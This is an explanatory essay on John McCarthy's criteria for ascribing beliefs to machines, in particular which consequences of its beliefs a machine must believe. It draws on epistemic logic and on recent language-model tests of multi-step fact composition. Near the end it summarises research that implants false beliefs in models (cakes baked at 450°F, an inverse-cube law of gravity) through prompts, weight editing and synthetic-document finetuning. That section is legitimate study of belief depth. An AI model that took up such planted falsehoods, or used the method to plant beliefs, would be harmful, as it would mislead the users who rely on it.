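# When is it right to say that a machine believes something? McCarthy's criteria for ascribing beliefs

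## What question were the criteria written to answer?

Ascription means describing a system as having a mental quality such as a belief, a goal or an intention. People ascribe beliefs to one another constantly and, more loosely, to dogs, companies and machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, set out seven conditions that a good assignment of beliefs to a machine should meet. Four of them, discussed below, concern the machine's beliefs as a set. The beliefs should include their own obvious consequences, change in a reasonable way, be as consistent as possible, and be no more numerous than necessary.

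McCarthy was thinking of thermostats, chess programs and shared mainframe computers. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since made the question more pressing. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether such models have minds, many users credit them with some degree of mental life, and the scientists who build and evaluate them often describe them in mental terms too. An engineer who reports that a model "believes" the user is a child is making the kind of statement McCarthy's criteria were meant to assess.

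### When an ascription is legitimate

McCarthy distinguished between whether ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate, useful, or logically required. He considered it legitimate if it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand how the machine is built, predict its behavior, or repair or improve it. He thought it was perhaps never logically required, even for humans, but that describing fairly briefly what is actually known about a machine's condition may require mental terms, or terms with the same structure.

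McCarthy's example is a customer who says that a booking machine knows he wants a reservation to Boston, and can give it to him, but won't. If he said this of a human clerk, we would learn that the clerk has received the request, so there is no point in repeating it, and that seats are available, so the obstacle is neither ignorance nor inability. If all of this is also true of the machine, the sentence is equally informative and therefore legitimate. If nothing in the machine corresponds to the difference between failing to register a request and declining it, the sentence is only a manner of speaking.

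McCarthy wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, so his test for belief does not involve consciousness or feeling. He declined to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X, it has no mental qualities at all". McCarthy (1996) later repeated in *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?* that mind has to be understood "a feature at a time". For example, some systems have a few beliefs but do not believe that they have them.

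*The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), a popular version of the argument, gives the example of someone remarking that a dog wants to go out. McCarthy thought the remark was useful because it connects with what the dog has done, what it may do next and the state of its nervous system, and because it matches similar remarks about people in an informative way. It isn't shorthand for a particular thing the dog did, since an owner can tell this from many different signs. It also doesn't predict a specific next move, and nobody knows enough about canine physiology for it to abbreviate a claim about the dog's nervous system. The speaker doesn't have to take a position on whether the dog knows that it is a dog. McCarthy had no patience with a person who shouts "This terminal hates me!" and hits it. He thought mental language about machines was worth using when it conveys something that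 other language cannot convey as conveniently.

### Why not just read the program?

McCarthy gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even when we have its complete text, or listing. He took this as the hard case because the listing determines what the program will do in any environment, and we can find out by simulating the program and environment together, so talk of beliefs might seem unnecessary.

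Ascribing beliefs to a program can be useful even when we have its code. Observers usually cannot see what state the program is in at a given moment, and the facts they can get may be easiest to express as beliefs and goals. Simulation may run a billion times too slowly, or need starting conditions that nobody has, while a person can often work out without a computer what a program with certain beliefs will do. Beliefs can also support general statements about a program's behaviour that no finite number of simulations would establish. They may be easier to understand than the details of the code, and they are likely to be close to what the designer had in mind. This helps in debugging, because a programmer can diagnose a fault as a false belief and then read only enough of the code to see how the program stores that belief and how it arose. Finally, the difference between two programs may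 be best described as a difference in what they believe.

The time-sharing systems of the 1970s, which divided one computer among many users, are a practical example. Suppose one user's program never starts. The system may believe that the user doesn't want to run it, that he has just run it, that he has used up his quota, or that the program needs a resource that isn't available. A technician can often test these hypotheses while knowing surprisingly little about how the system works inside.

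All six reasons are epistemological, as McCarthy acknowledged, because they come from limits on what observers can find out and compute. The case for ascribing beliefs is therefore strongest where those limits are most severe. He wrote that ascription is most straightforward for machines of known structure and most useful for things whose structure is very incompletely known. Language models belong in both classes, and are McCarthy's case of the complete listing on an enormous scale. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), researchers have perfect access to every number in such a model, while the procedures it carries out with them remain opaque.

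McCarthy never expected an ascription of beliefs to predict everything. In computing, a higher level of description can fully determine what happens at that level, so a chip designer can ignore the chemistry of transistors and a programmer can ignore the chip. But descriptions of humans in mental terms, or of societies in terms of goals, are always incomplete. They fail to account for some behaviour even if the underlying machinery is fully deterministic.

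McCarthy also thought that some programs need their own criteria for ascribing knowledge. A program that plans trips, for example, has to ascribe knowledge to travel agents and airline reservation computers, and perhaps a passive sort of knowledge to books.

### From belief predicates to a second-order definition

To state such criteria, McCarthy introduced some notation. Let *s* be a state of the machine and *p* a sentence in some language *L*. A belief predicate, *B(s,p)*, is a rule that gives an answer for every such pair: true if the machine counts as believing *p* when it is in state *s*, and false otherwise. All the sentences that the rule marks as true in state *s* make up the machine's belief set:

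Bel(*s*) = { *p* : *B(s,p)* is true }

The person doing the describing picks the language *L* for convenience. Nothing in the notation implies that the machine stores sentences of *L*, or any sentences, so one can write down the beliefs of a dog or a corporation in English without supposing that it thinks in English. (McCarthy later came to prefer propositions to sentences as the things believed, but he regarded the 1979 argument as neutral on the point.)

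An engineer who knows the design of a single machine can write down a belief predicate for it. Suppose a cash machine has a memory cell that holds 1 when an account is empty. The engineer can stipulate that the machine believes "the account is empty" in exactly the states where the cell holds 1. McCarthy called this an ad hoc first-order structural definition. It is first-order because it assigns beliefs directly, and structural because it refers to the machine's internal state, whereas a behavioural definition would refer to what the machine does or would do.

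A general definition of this type would need two more arguments, *B(W,M,s,p)*, and would have to give the right beliefs for any machine *M* in any world *W*. McCarthy could not see how to write one and thought it was impossible.

McCarthy did not prove this, but he hoped that logicians would find a theorem showing which definitions can be reduced to first-order ones and which cannot. He supported the claim with several considerations instead. Behaviour is a poor guide to any single belief, because one mental quality can keep another from showing. For example, I may think you are thick-headed but be too polite to say so. Structure is a poor guide across machines, because engineers can build the same information processing out of relays, neurons or logic gates. People also do not seem to follow a definition when they ascribe beliefs. *Ascriptionism* (1983) describes a child who says that Fido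 thinks the bone is in her left hand. The child has no rule of the form "X believes Y if and only if…". Even adults are puzzled at first when asked for one, and then give answers that are easy to fault. Their judgments about odd cases can also change with circumstances that they later call irrelevant. This is good evidence that nobody has the definition, but weaker evidence that none exists. McCarthy granted that a rule might in principle describe the child's practice without being in the child's head.

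McCarthy got round the problem with a second-order definition of belief, a predicate *β(W,M,B)* that is true when *B* is a good notion of belief for machine *M* in world *W*. *B* is itself a predicate that sorts sentences into believed and not believed, so *β* sorts whole belief predicates into good and bad. In notes for a talk, *Ascribing mental qualities* (1987), he described such definitions as "based on satisfying axioms". Mathematics has many of them. The axioms for a group, for instance, state the conditions a collection of objects must satisfy to be a group, without singling out any particular collection.

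A "good" *B* assigns beliefs that agree with our ideas of what that machine would believe, including false beliefs. Because *β* applies to whole belief structures, McCarthy needed a further rule for individual beliefs. Under his rule, the machine believes *p* in state *s* if *B(s,p)* holds for every reasonably good *B*. Suppose two predicates pass the test, and both assign to a booking program the sentence "the customer wants to fly to Boston", but only one assigns "the customer is in a hurry". Then the program believes the first sentence, but we haven't established that it believes the second.

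McCarthy named several philosophers who had worked on similar questions before him. Rudolf Carnap, in a section of *Meaning and Necessity* on robots, had argued that analysing a system's structure, where possible, is a more powerful method than studying its behaviour. Hilary Putnam had proposed in 1970 what amounted to second-order definitions of psychological properties. Daniel Dennett had given reasons very similar to McCarthy's in 1971 for describing machines in mental terms. McCarthy saw his own contribution as criteria for ascribing particular qualities to particular machines. He also thought Dennett had ascribed too much to chess programs, whose beliefs were almost always about the position on the board rather than chess in general.

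### Concepts that live inside a theory

McCarthy refused to define belief outright partly because he thought some concepts have meaning only within an approximate theory, one that simplifies the world. He held that nobody can define such concepts more precisely than the theory allows.

McCarthy's standard example goes back at least to a short note, *Definitions Relative to an Approximate Theory* (1975). One ski instructor says that a pupil wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees. Another disagrees and says the trouble was that he didn't put his weight on his downhill ski. In the 1979 version, they look at a film and agree that the first was right. The film shows only the fall that took place, but they can settle the matter because they share a theory of skiing. In that theory, the bend of the knees and the distribution of weight are separate quantities, so it makes sense to change one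 and hold the rest fixed. The claim still depends on the facts, and *Ascribing mental qualities* notes that it would fail if the skier had hit a tree root.

McCarthy's general account pairs a detailed theory *T*, which describes the world by states *s*, with an approximate theory *T′*, which uses simpler states *s′*. Wherever *T′* applies, each *s* has a corresponding *s′*, and certain quantities agree: *f(s) = f′(s′)*. *T′* may also contain quantities *g′(s′)* that have no counterpart in *T*. One can sometimes construct a counterpart *g(s)*, but it will usually look arbitrary, because people have only used *g′* within the simpler theory.

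*Ascriptionism* treats belief as a term of this kind. It belongs to an informal theory in which people and animals do what they think will achieve their goals, and it need not correspond to any clearly defined part of a wiring diagram. Some claims about belief can still be definite. In a later paper, *Approximate Objects and Approximate Theories*, McCarthy observed that it is definite that climbers reached the top of Mount Everest in 1953, even though nobody can say exactly which rock and ice make up the mountain. Similarly, there may be a plain answer to whether a machine believes the room is cold, even if there is no fact about precisely where its beliefs begin and end.

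### The seven conditions

The approximate second-order definition that McCarthy went on to give counts a belief predicate as good to the extent that it meets these conditions:

1. The belief set contains sufficiently obvious consequences of some of its members.
2. The belief set changes in a reasonable way. New beliefs follow from old ones, at least plausibly, or come in as messages or observations, and the set does not change too rapidly.
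3. The beliefs are as consistent as possible.
4. Some of the beliefs express goals, and the machine does what it believes will achieve them.
5. If the machine makes assertions, it believes what it asserts, unless there is reason to ascribe to it a goal that involves lying.
6. Where the case calls for it, the machine has introspective beliefs, that is, beliefs about its own knowledge and wants.
7. The ascription is economical. It uses the fewest and least changeable beliefs that still account for the machine's behaviour and internal changes.

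The four criteria examined below are the first, second, third and seventh of these. The other three matter mostly because they tie the belief set to the machine. The condition on action matters most, because without it one could ascribe the theorems of geometry to a parking meter and still meet the demands for consistency and obvious consequences. Under this condition, a belief predicate is better when more of the machine's behaviour is sensible given the beliefs and goals the predicate assigns. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* calls this the "principle of rationality".

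Under the condition on assertions, a machine's own statements count as evidence of what it believes. If a cash machine displays a message that an account is empty, it believes the account is empty, unless we have reason to think a lie would serve its purposes. McCarthy illustrated introspection with a program that believes it does not know how to fly to Boston. Few machines of his day had beliefs about beliefs, but he expected that programs would need them to reason about what information they lacked and where to get it.

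Most of the conditions are matters of degree. McCarthy wrote about what "we like" and "we prefer", and he thought the criteria should stay rather vague even after further work.

### The thermostat

McCarthy tried the definition on a household thermostat, partly, he admitted, to provoke people who thought talk of machine beliefs was sloppy. The example did provoke the philosopher John Searle. The thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. The simplest belief predicate for the thermostat covers three sentences. With the dial at 20 degrees, the predicate works as follows.

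| Room temperature | Belief ascribed | What the thermostat does |
|---|---|---|
| 19 degrees or lower | The room is too cold | Turns the heat on |
| Between 19 and 21 degrees | The room is OK | Leaves the heat as it is |
| 21 degrees or higher | The room is too hot | Turns the heat off |

The thermostat also has one goal, that the room should be OK. This goal and the thermostat's beliefs together explain each entry in the last column. In the middle row, the heat may be on or off, depending on whether the room has been warming up or cooling down. The thermostat does nothing in either case, as one would expect of something that wants the room to be OK and believes that it is.

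The thermostat has no opinion about the weather, about who won the battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heat is on. It doesn't believe that it believes the room is too hot, and *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* adds that it doesn't believe it is a thermostat. It can believe "The room is too cold" without understanding the concept "too cold". McCarthy wrote that the sentence's internal structure "is a part of our language, not its".

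McCarthy then checked the ascription against his conditions. He said the beliefs are consistent because they are independent of one another. That is an odd reason, since the three sentences exclude one another. A better one is that the predicate never assigns two of them to the same state. The beliefs arise from observation, as the condition on change requires, and they lead to action that serves the goal. The condition on assertions does not apply, because the thermostat communicates only commands, which he had left out of the discussion. The thermostat does no reasoning either. McCarthy did not ask whether a thermostat that believes the room is too cold must also believe that it is not too hot, which looks like an obvious consequence.

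McCarthy also considered a richer predicate, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He wasn't sure which predicate was better. But allowing for a faulty thermometer requires the richer one, because only a belief about the actual temperature can be wrong by some number of degrees.

McCarthy conceded that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat has only a modest benefit, because people can understand a thermostat well without doing so. The benefit is that the same three beliefs can be ascribed to all thermostats, even though they measure and represent temperature by different mechanisms. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* he compared the case to arithmetic, where we wouldn't bother with the concept of number if we only ever had to deal with zero and one.

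The ascription becomes useful when something goes wrong. The same article quotes instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control placed on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot and make the bed too cold. A false belief explains the fault in a way that any customer can follow. When the upstairs rooms in McCarthy's own house grew too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed they were too cold, or whether the furnace thermostat had a false belief about the water. Neither was mistaken. A stuck valve had kept a controller from shutting off the hot water. There was no reason to say the system knew it had failed, since it could neither report the failure nor adapt to it. McCarthy was even willing to say that a thermostat with its wires cut still knows whether the room is too cold, because this would help whoever came to repair it.

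### Language models and probes

Much of the current evidence on the conditions comes from language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of numerical weights fixed by training. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that it takes in a text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program then picks a likely token, adds it to the text and feeds the result back in. The text the model takes in is its context. A new prompt changes the context but not the weights, so the state *s* in McCarthy's notation has to cover both. Many recent models also produce written reasoning before they answer or act, and this reasoning becomes part of the context for the answer or action.

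A probe is a separate, simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a network's internal activity. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), probes decode where a model playing a grid game takes itself to be, whether it has a key and whether a door is open. They do this once just before the model writes its reasoning and again just after, immediately before it acts. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained probes for truth on 800 true and 800 false statements, then used them to check whether a model that plays a historical figure comes to represent that figure's errors as true. They use "belief" as shorthand for what the probes and their behavioural tests pick up, and they warn that a probe may be tracking something related, such as how coherent a statement is or how likely it is to appear in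 text.

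## Which consequences of its beliefs must a machine also believe?

The first condition McCarthy set in 1979 is that a machine's belief set contains "sufficiently 'obvious' consequences of some of its members". The set doesn't have to be closed under any rule of inference, that is, to contain everything the rule yields from its members. McCarthy did not define "obvious".

A machine must believe some of the consequences of its beliefs, because beliefs mostly help to predict behaviour in combination. Suppose a booking program believes that a customer wants to fly on Tuesday and that Tuesday's flights are full. We can predict little from these two beliefs about what it will do next unless it also believes that it can't give him what he wants. But it would be absurd to require a machine to believe every consequence. Suppose a chess program believes the rules of chess and has correct beliefs about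 the position on the board. Whether White can force a win follows from these by logic alone, so a program that believed all the consequences of its beliefs would never fail to win when it could force a win.

### Immediate consequences

McCarthy had been working with a similar idea for two decades. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1958) proposed the advice taker, a program that people would improve by telling it facts in a logical language instead of rewriting its code. He said that a program has common sense if it automatically deduces "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what people tell it and what it already knows.

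A conclusion was "immediate" if one routine in the advice taker could draw it from a list of premises in a single step. At least in the first version, the routine would write down every such conclusion. It would probably use a single rule, which combined modus ponens (from "p" and "if p then q", infer "q") with the substitution of particular things for variables. The program would work in cycles, drawing conclusions and obeying any that had the form of commands, which might start the routine again on a new list. McCarthy insisted that the program should never run the routine on everything it knew at once, because that would take too long. Any intelligence the program had would be in the procedures that chose the premises.

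McCarthy's example was a man who is sitting at his desk at home, where his car is too, and wants to be at the airport. From sixteen premises about places, walking, driving and wanting, the program has to derive eight propositions, roughly in order, the last of which is that the man should walk to his car. Even this everyday problem takes several rounds of deduction, though the premises are few and well chosen.

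In *Discussion of the Paper*, the logician Bar-Hillel told McCarthy that the work belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He thought the decisive question was how a machine with many millions of facts in memory would pick out the few it needed as premises. McCarthy replied that he had deliberately left "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport" out of the premises. People know a great many places and surely don't store a sentence for each journey between them, so he thought it would be cheating to give the machine such sentences at the start. Yet we would say that a man believed he could drive to the airport before he ever thought about it, which means that believing something is different from having it in memory. The 1979 condition allows for this, since a belief predicate can assign a sentence to a machine that has never stored it.

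### Logical omniscience

The best-known logical theory of belief makes no distinction between obvious consequences and remote ones. It comes from a 1962 book by the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* explains, Hintikka interpreted knowledge and belief in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. If W′ is the set of worlds that an agent considers possible, then:

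The agent believes φ if and only if φ is true at every world in W′.

If someone does not know whether it is raining in Boston, her W′ includes worlds where it is raining there and worlds where it is not. When she learns that it is raining, W′ no longer includes the worlds where it is not.

Suppose she believes both "p" and "if p then q". Both are true at every world in W′, so q is true at every world in W′ too, and she believes it. The same argument works for a proof of any length, because valid reasoning never leads from truths to a falsehood at any world. She also believes every tautology, since a tautology is true at all worlds. Logicians call this idealisation logical omniscience. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, points out the absurd result that anyone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a short list of basic laws about whole numbers, would know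 all its theorems. Hintikka (1989), in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, agreed that people are obviously not like this.

Machines don't believe all the consequences of their beliefs. A finite machine could believe infinitely many consequences without storing them all, but it can't always work out what follows from its beliefs. Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it follows from the usual axioms. Any machine that believes those axioms will therefore answer some questions about what follows from them wrongly or not at all.

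A machine can fail to believe many consequences of its beliefs because they take too long to find. Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, mention adversaries in computer security who cannot factor a large number. The factors follow from the number by arithmetic, so an omniscient eavesdropper would know them and could read messages whose secrecy depends on them. If we ascribed belief in the factors to a real eavesdropping program, we would wrongly predict that it could read the messages. A machine that already believed every consequence of its beliefs would also have nothing to compute. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's complaint that computation is "unintelligible as an activity of a deductively omniscient agent".

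### A hundred easy steps

Much of the problem remains even if we demand only the easy inferences, for example by requiring a belief set to be closed under modus ponens but under no harder rule.

Take a machine that stores the sentence p0 and a hundred conditionals, p0→p1, p1→p2, and so on up to p99→p100. Call this stored set S0, and let each round of inference add whatever modus ponens yields from the set so far:

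S(n+1) = S(n) together with every q for which p and p→q are both in S(n)

In the first round, p0 is the only sentence that matches the "if" part of a conditional, so the round adds only p1. The second round adds p2, and so on until the hundredth adds p100. Further rounds add nothing, so the set after a hundred rounds, S100, is the smallest closed set that contains what the machine stores. If we require closure, the machine must believe p100, which takes a hundred steps to derive from what it has in memory.

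No step in the chain is harder than any other, so there is no natural place to stop. A conclusion reached through a series of obvious steps may not itself be obvious, even though it follows logically from the premises. The same problem arises beyond chains of conditionals, because logicians break proofs down into steps that are each easy to check. If we allow enough kinds of easy step, and require a machine to believe everything that follows by them, we are again requiring it to be logically omniscient.

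McCarthy's looser wording avoids this. A belief set that contains S0 and p1 already includes an obvious consequence of some of its members, so it doesn't have to include p2, even though p2 follows just as obviously from p1 and a stored conditional. But the condition doesn't settle which consequences the set should include. In the advice taker, this would have depended on which premises the program happened to put on the same list.

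### Where later logicians drew the line

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed in 1984 that there are two kinds of belief. An agent's explicit beliefs are the ones it actively holds, and its implicit beliefs are everything that follows from them. Logical omniscience correctly describes implicit beliefs, but explicit beliefs need a weaker logic. In the example, p100 is an implicit belief, and how far along the chain the explicit beliefs go is a separate question.

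It is hard to make a logic of explicit belief weak enough without making it too weak. Halpern and Pucella describe one technique, which is to let the agent consider impossible worlds, where the laws of logic fail. If p and p→q are true at such a world and q isn't, an agent who considers that world possible can believe the first two without believing q. But this can remove obvious consequences as easily as remote ones. Kaplan and Schubert object in *A computational model of belief* (2000) that many logics of explicit belief are too weak in this way. A person who believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs clearly believes that Fido is a dog, but we can't infer this in those logics.

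Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern started from the idea that nobody can have beliefs about a concept they are unaware of. In the logic of *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988), an agent explicitly believes φ at a world w if φ is true at every world in W′ and φ also belongs to A(w), the set of sentences the agent is aware of. In their first version, modus ponens still held, because someone who is aware of "if p then q" is already aware of the concepts in q. To allow for agents who don't draw such conclusions, they introduced general awareness, where A(w) can be any set of sentences.

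This solves the problem of the chain, since we can put p1 in the awareness set and leave p2 out. But *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) criticises the definition for counting some things as explicit knowledge that shouldn't be, and gives an example from school geometry. Suppose a student knows the axioms and has read the statement of a theorem, but hasn't found a proof. The theorem follows from what she knows and she is aware of it, so by Fagin and Halpern's definition she explicitly knows it. The definition is also too permissive. Halpern and Pucella restate a theorem that for any finite list of sentences, there is an awareness structure in which the agent knows exactly the sentences on the list. To prove it, let W′ be empty, so that every sentence is trivially true at all the worlds in it, and let A(w) be the list. If we insist that the agent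 considers at least one world possible, the sentences on the list must be consistent with one another, but the agent still doesn't have to believe any particular consequence of them. Awareness logic can therefore describe a machine that believes whichever consequences we choose, but it doesn't help us choose them.

Kurt Konolige's 1986 deduction model represents an agent's reasoning explicitly. Each agent has some basic beliefs and a set of deduction rules, and it believes whatever the rules yield. If the rules are incomplete, the agent can't derive some consequences of its beliefs, so it isn't omniscient. However, its beliefs are closed under the rules it has. An agent with modus ponens therefore believes p100, and removing the rule to prevent this may also remove the belief about Fido.

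Kaplan and Schubert also make the believer's reasoning part of the theory, but they allow it to be any computation that always finishes. Their believer has a "belief machine" with two functions. TELL(S, φ) returns the machine's new state after it receives the sentence φ in state S. ASK(S, φ) returns its yes-or-no answer to a query about φ in state S. The machine believes exactly the sentences for which ASK returns yes, which makes ASK a belief predicate in McCarthy's sense. The belief machine covers only what the agent can see "with no conscious effort", and harder reasoning happens outside it. For example, most people who can tell you that 12 isn't prime will say they have long known it, even if they never considered the question. Asked about 97, they have to stop and work it out, and they are less likely to say they knew all along.

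The chain of conditionals is also a problem for simulation, in which one agent predicts another's beliefs by imagining itself in the other's place. Kaplan and Schubert asked when this is safe, and their proof that it works assumes that telling a machine something it already believes leaves its belief set unchanged. A machine that takes one step of modus ponens whenever it answers a query violates this assumption. If it starts with p0 and the hundred conditionals, it answers yes to p1 and no to p2. If it is then told p1, which it already believes, it stores p1, and its answer to p2 becomes yes because p2 is now only one step away. We could have the machine ignore any message that it already believes, but then its beliefs would depend on the order in which it was told things, which another of their assumptions forbids. A machine that always looks one step ahead can have beliefs by their definition,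 but their proof doesn't show that we can predict those beliefs by simulation.

More recently, Klassen and colleagues argue that a single category of explicit belief isn't enough, because the amount of thought we expect from an agent depends on the situation. In their logic, a sentence is believed at level k if confirming it takes at most k units of effort. Simple elimination requires no units. Each unit is one split into cases, which means supposing first that p is true and then that p is false, and checking that the sentence is believed in both cases.

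In this logic, the whole chain of a hundred conditionals, up to p100, is in level zero. The conditional p0→p1 leaves two alternatives, that p0 is false or that p1 is true. The stored sentence p0 eliminates the first, which leaves p1. In the same way p1 gives p2, and so on up to p100. But as Klassen and colleagues point out, an agent that believes "p or q" and "if p or q, then r" may not have r at level zero. It needs to split on p, which puts r in level one, even though r takes only one application of modus ponens and p100 takes a hundred.

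### Obvious to whom?

This ranking is reasonable for a conventional computer program, which can run through a hundred stored conditionals in far less than a second. A person with the same conditionals on a sheet of paper would find r immediately but need several minutes for p100. Whether a consequence is obvious therefore depends on who or what has to draw it.

McCarthy called a belief predicate good if it agrees with our ideas of what the machine would believe, which suggests that the observer's judgment counts. But he also wanted the ascribed beliefs to account for what the machine does, and for this purpose it doesn't matter how quickly the observer draws an inference. An engineer who sees at once that two database entries conflict will make bad predictions if she assumes that the database program also detects the conflict. Kaplan and Schubert use the believer's own mechanism, not the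 observer's, to determine which inferences are automatic. They assume that all the believers in their theory have the same mechanism, which they think is a reasonable first approximation for people. It is a poor approximation when a person is trying to predict a pocket calculator or a language model.

If a machine's obvious consequences are just the ones it draws, no machine can ever violate the condition, and the condition is empty. We need grounds for expecting a machine to draw a consequence even in cases where it fails to. Suppose a booking program regularly refuses to sell seats on flights that have left. We then have good reason to treat "I can't sell this seat" as an obvious consequence, for that program, of "this flight has left". If it then sells a seat on a departed flight, this counts against saying that it believed the flight had left. The step has to be easy for the machine,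 and our evidence that it is easy has to come from other steps of the same kind. Researchers have started to collect such evidence for language models.

### Chains of facts without written reasoning

Suppose a language model is asked which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model that has both facts in its weights could work out the answer by writing down the first fact, then the second. If it has to answer immediately, with no written reasoning, it must combine them internally, and whether it succeeds shows whether it could easily draw the conclusion from what it already had.

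Early tests found that models were poor at combining facts. Some of their apparent successes were spurious, because a model may have seen the first and last items in a chain of facts together in its training text, or reached the answer by a shortcut. Researchers tried to rule this out by training models on invented facts, but models were much worse at combining these than at combining facts from their original training.

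A set of questions from January 2026 combines real facts in ways that are unlikely to occur in any text. One three-step question asks for the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Pushkin's age at death. (He died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is the goldenrod.) The share of correct immediate answers was as follows:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
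|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four steps. Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini's reasoning, so the test counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated Gemini's scores. Much stronger models have come out since, so the table shows the limit as of the end of 2025, but the trend from GPT-4 onwards is clear enough.

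The results for Opus 4 and Gemini were also obtained by adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. These numbers carry no information about the answer but give the network more positions at which to compute. Without them, Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%, and Opus 4's to 17% and 5%. Meaningless text can apparently determine whether a model is able to reach a consequence, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to identify the model's beliefs from its weights alone.

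The way the facts depend on one another matters a good deal. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 correctly added the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died in all 128 attempts. A model can look up those two facts side by side, but in the Tesla question it needs the first fact before it can look up the second. Performance also depends on where the facts are. When the prompt contained tables with all the relevant facts, and repeated them, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-step question correctly and more than three quarters of the four-step ones. The subject makes a difference too. On a selection of better-known facts, Opus 4's two-step score rose from 31% to 52%. Kaplan and Schubert expected something like this of believers in general. They saw no reason to think that the inferences a complicated mechanism makes automatically would follow any simple logical pattern.

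So we should credit these models with some of the two-step consequences of their beliefs, but not all. A belief predicate for Gemini 3 Pro can reasonably include the consequence about Tesla and radon if the model reliably gives that answer, and leave out another of the same form if it doesn't.

### What writing changes

A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If it must answer at once, it has to find the first fact early enough for later layers to use it in looking up the second. Each further step leaves fewer layers for the rest. If the model can write before answering, it can put "37" into its context, and on the next pass it only has to find the 37th state. The advice taker was meant to work in much the same way, adding the conclusions from one cycle to the list of premises for the next.

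A model that answers immediately may get as far as p2 or p3 in the chain before it fails. With written reasoning it can go much further, as long as it makes no mistakes. By Kaplan and Schubert's standard, the model doesn't believe p100 at first, because p100 takes deliberate reflection, but it comes to believe it once the reasoning is done. This fits McCarthy's notation well, because writing out the chain changes the model's context and therefore its state *s*, which may change its beliefs.

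Someone who only ever sees a chatbot's final answers may reasonably care less about this. For her purposes, the system includes its written reasoning, so more consequences count as obvious. We could keep both descriptions by adapting the levels in Klassen and colleagues' logic, although their unit of effort doesn't suit a language model. With each belief, we could state how much written reasoning the model is allowed, saying, for example, that it believes one thing with none and another within a thousand tokens.

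### Implanted facts and their implications

We can also find out which consequences a model draws by giving it a new belief and seeing what else changes. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) implanted false facts in language models, such as that cakes are normally baked at 450°F (the standard temperature is 350°F). The false facts ranged from plausible recent news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, to contradictions of basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

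They compared three methods. The simplest was a system prompt, standing instructions in the model's context, that argued for the false fact as convincingly as possible. The second, mechanistic editing, made targeted changes to the parts of the network associated with a fact. In the third, synthetic document finetuning, a language model wrote news articles, textbook passages and other documents from a world where the fact is true, and the target model trained on 40,000 of these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Most experiments used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

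Slocum and colleagues measured "belief depth" in three ways, the first of which, generality, is close to McCarthy's condition. They asked a model with the cake belief to write code for a smart oven, to discuss temperature safety in commercial bakeries, and to estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, which depends on how long the ovens last. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one better. Across 24 false facts, both the prompt and the synthetic documents changed the answers to such indirect questions, though less reliably for the most outlandish facts. Some of these questions were only distantly related to the false fact. For example, a false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Mechanistic editing did badly, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a fact and leaving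 the model's other answers unchanged. If a model answers that cakes bake at 450°F but programs the oven for 350°F, there is little point in ascribing the first belief to it.

The models trained on the synthetic documents may not have inferred all of these consequences themselves. The documents came from a detailed description of the imaginary world that included possible implications of the false fact, so the models may have recalled some of them. The coding tasks are better evidence of inference because they look very different from the training documents.

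The second measure was robustness. The researchers told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the false fact, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. The beliefs that came from a prompt mostly collapsed, while those from synthetic documents mostly survived, except for some of the most implausible. Yet the prompted models had drawn the consequences of the false fact quite well, as people do when they accept something for the sake of argument. A machine can therefore do well on the first condition, drawing many of a claim's consequences, and still drop the claim as soon as someone questions it.

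Slocum and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing, up to about 1,200 tokens to think critically about the implanted facts, but this had almost no effect on whether it found its mistakes. In one case it recalled that 350°F is the common advice for cakes and still chose 450°F. Reasoning in writing can let a model reach more distant consequences of a belief without leading it to question the belief.

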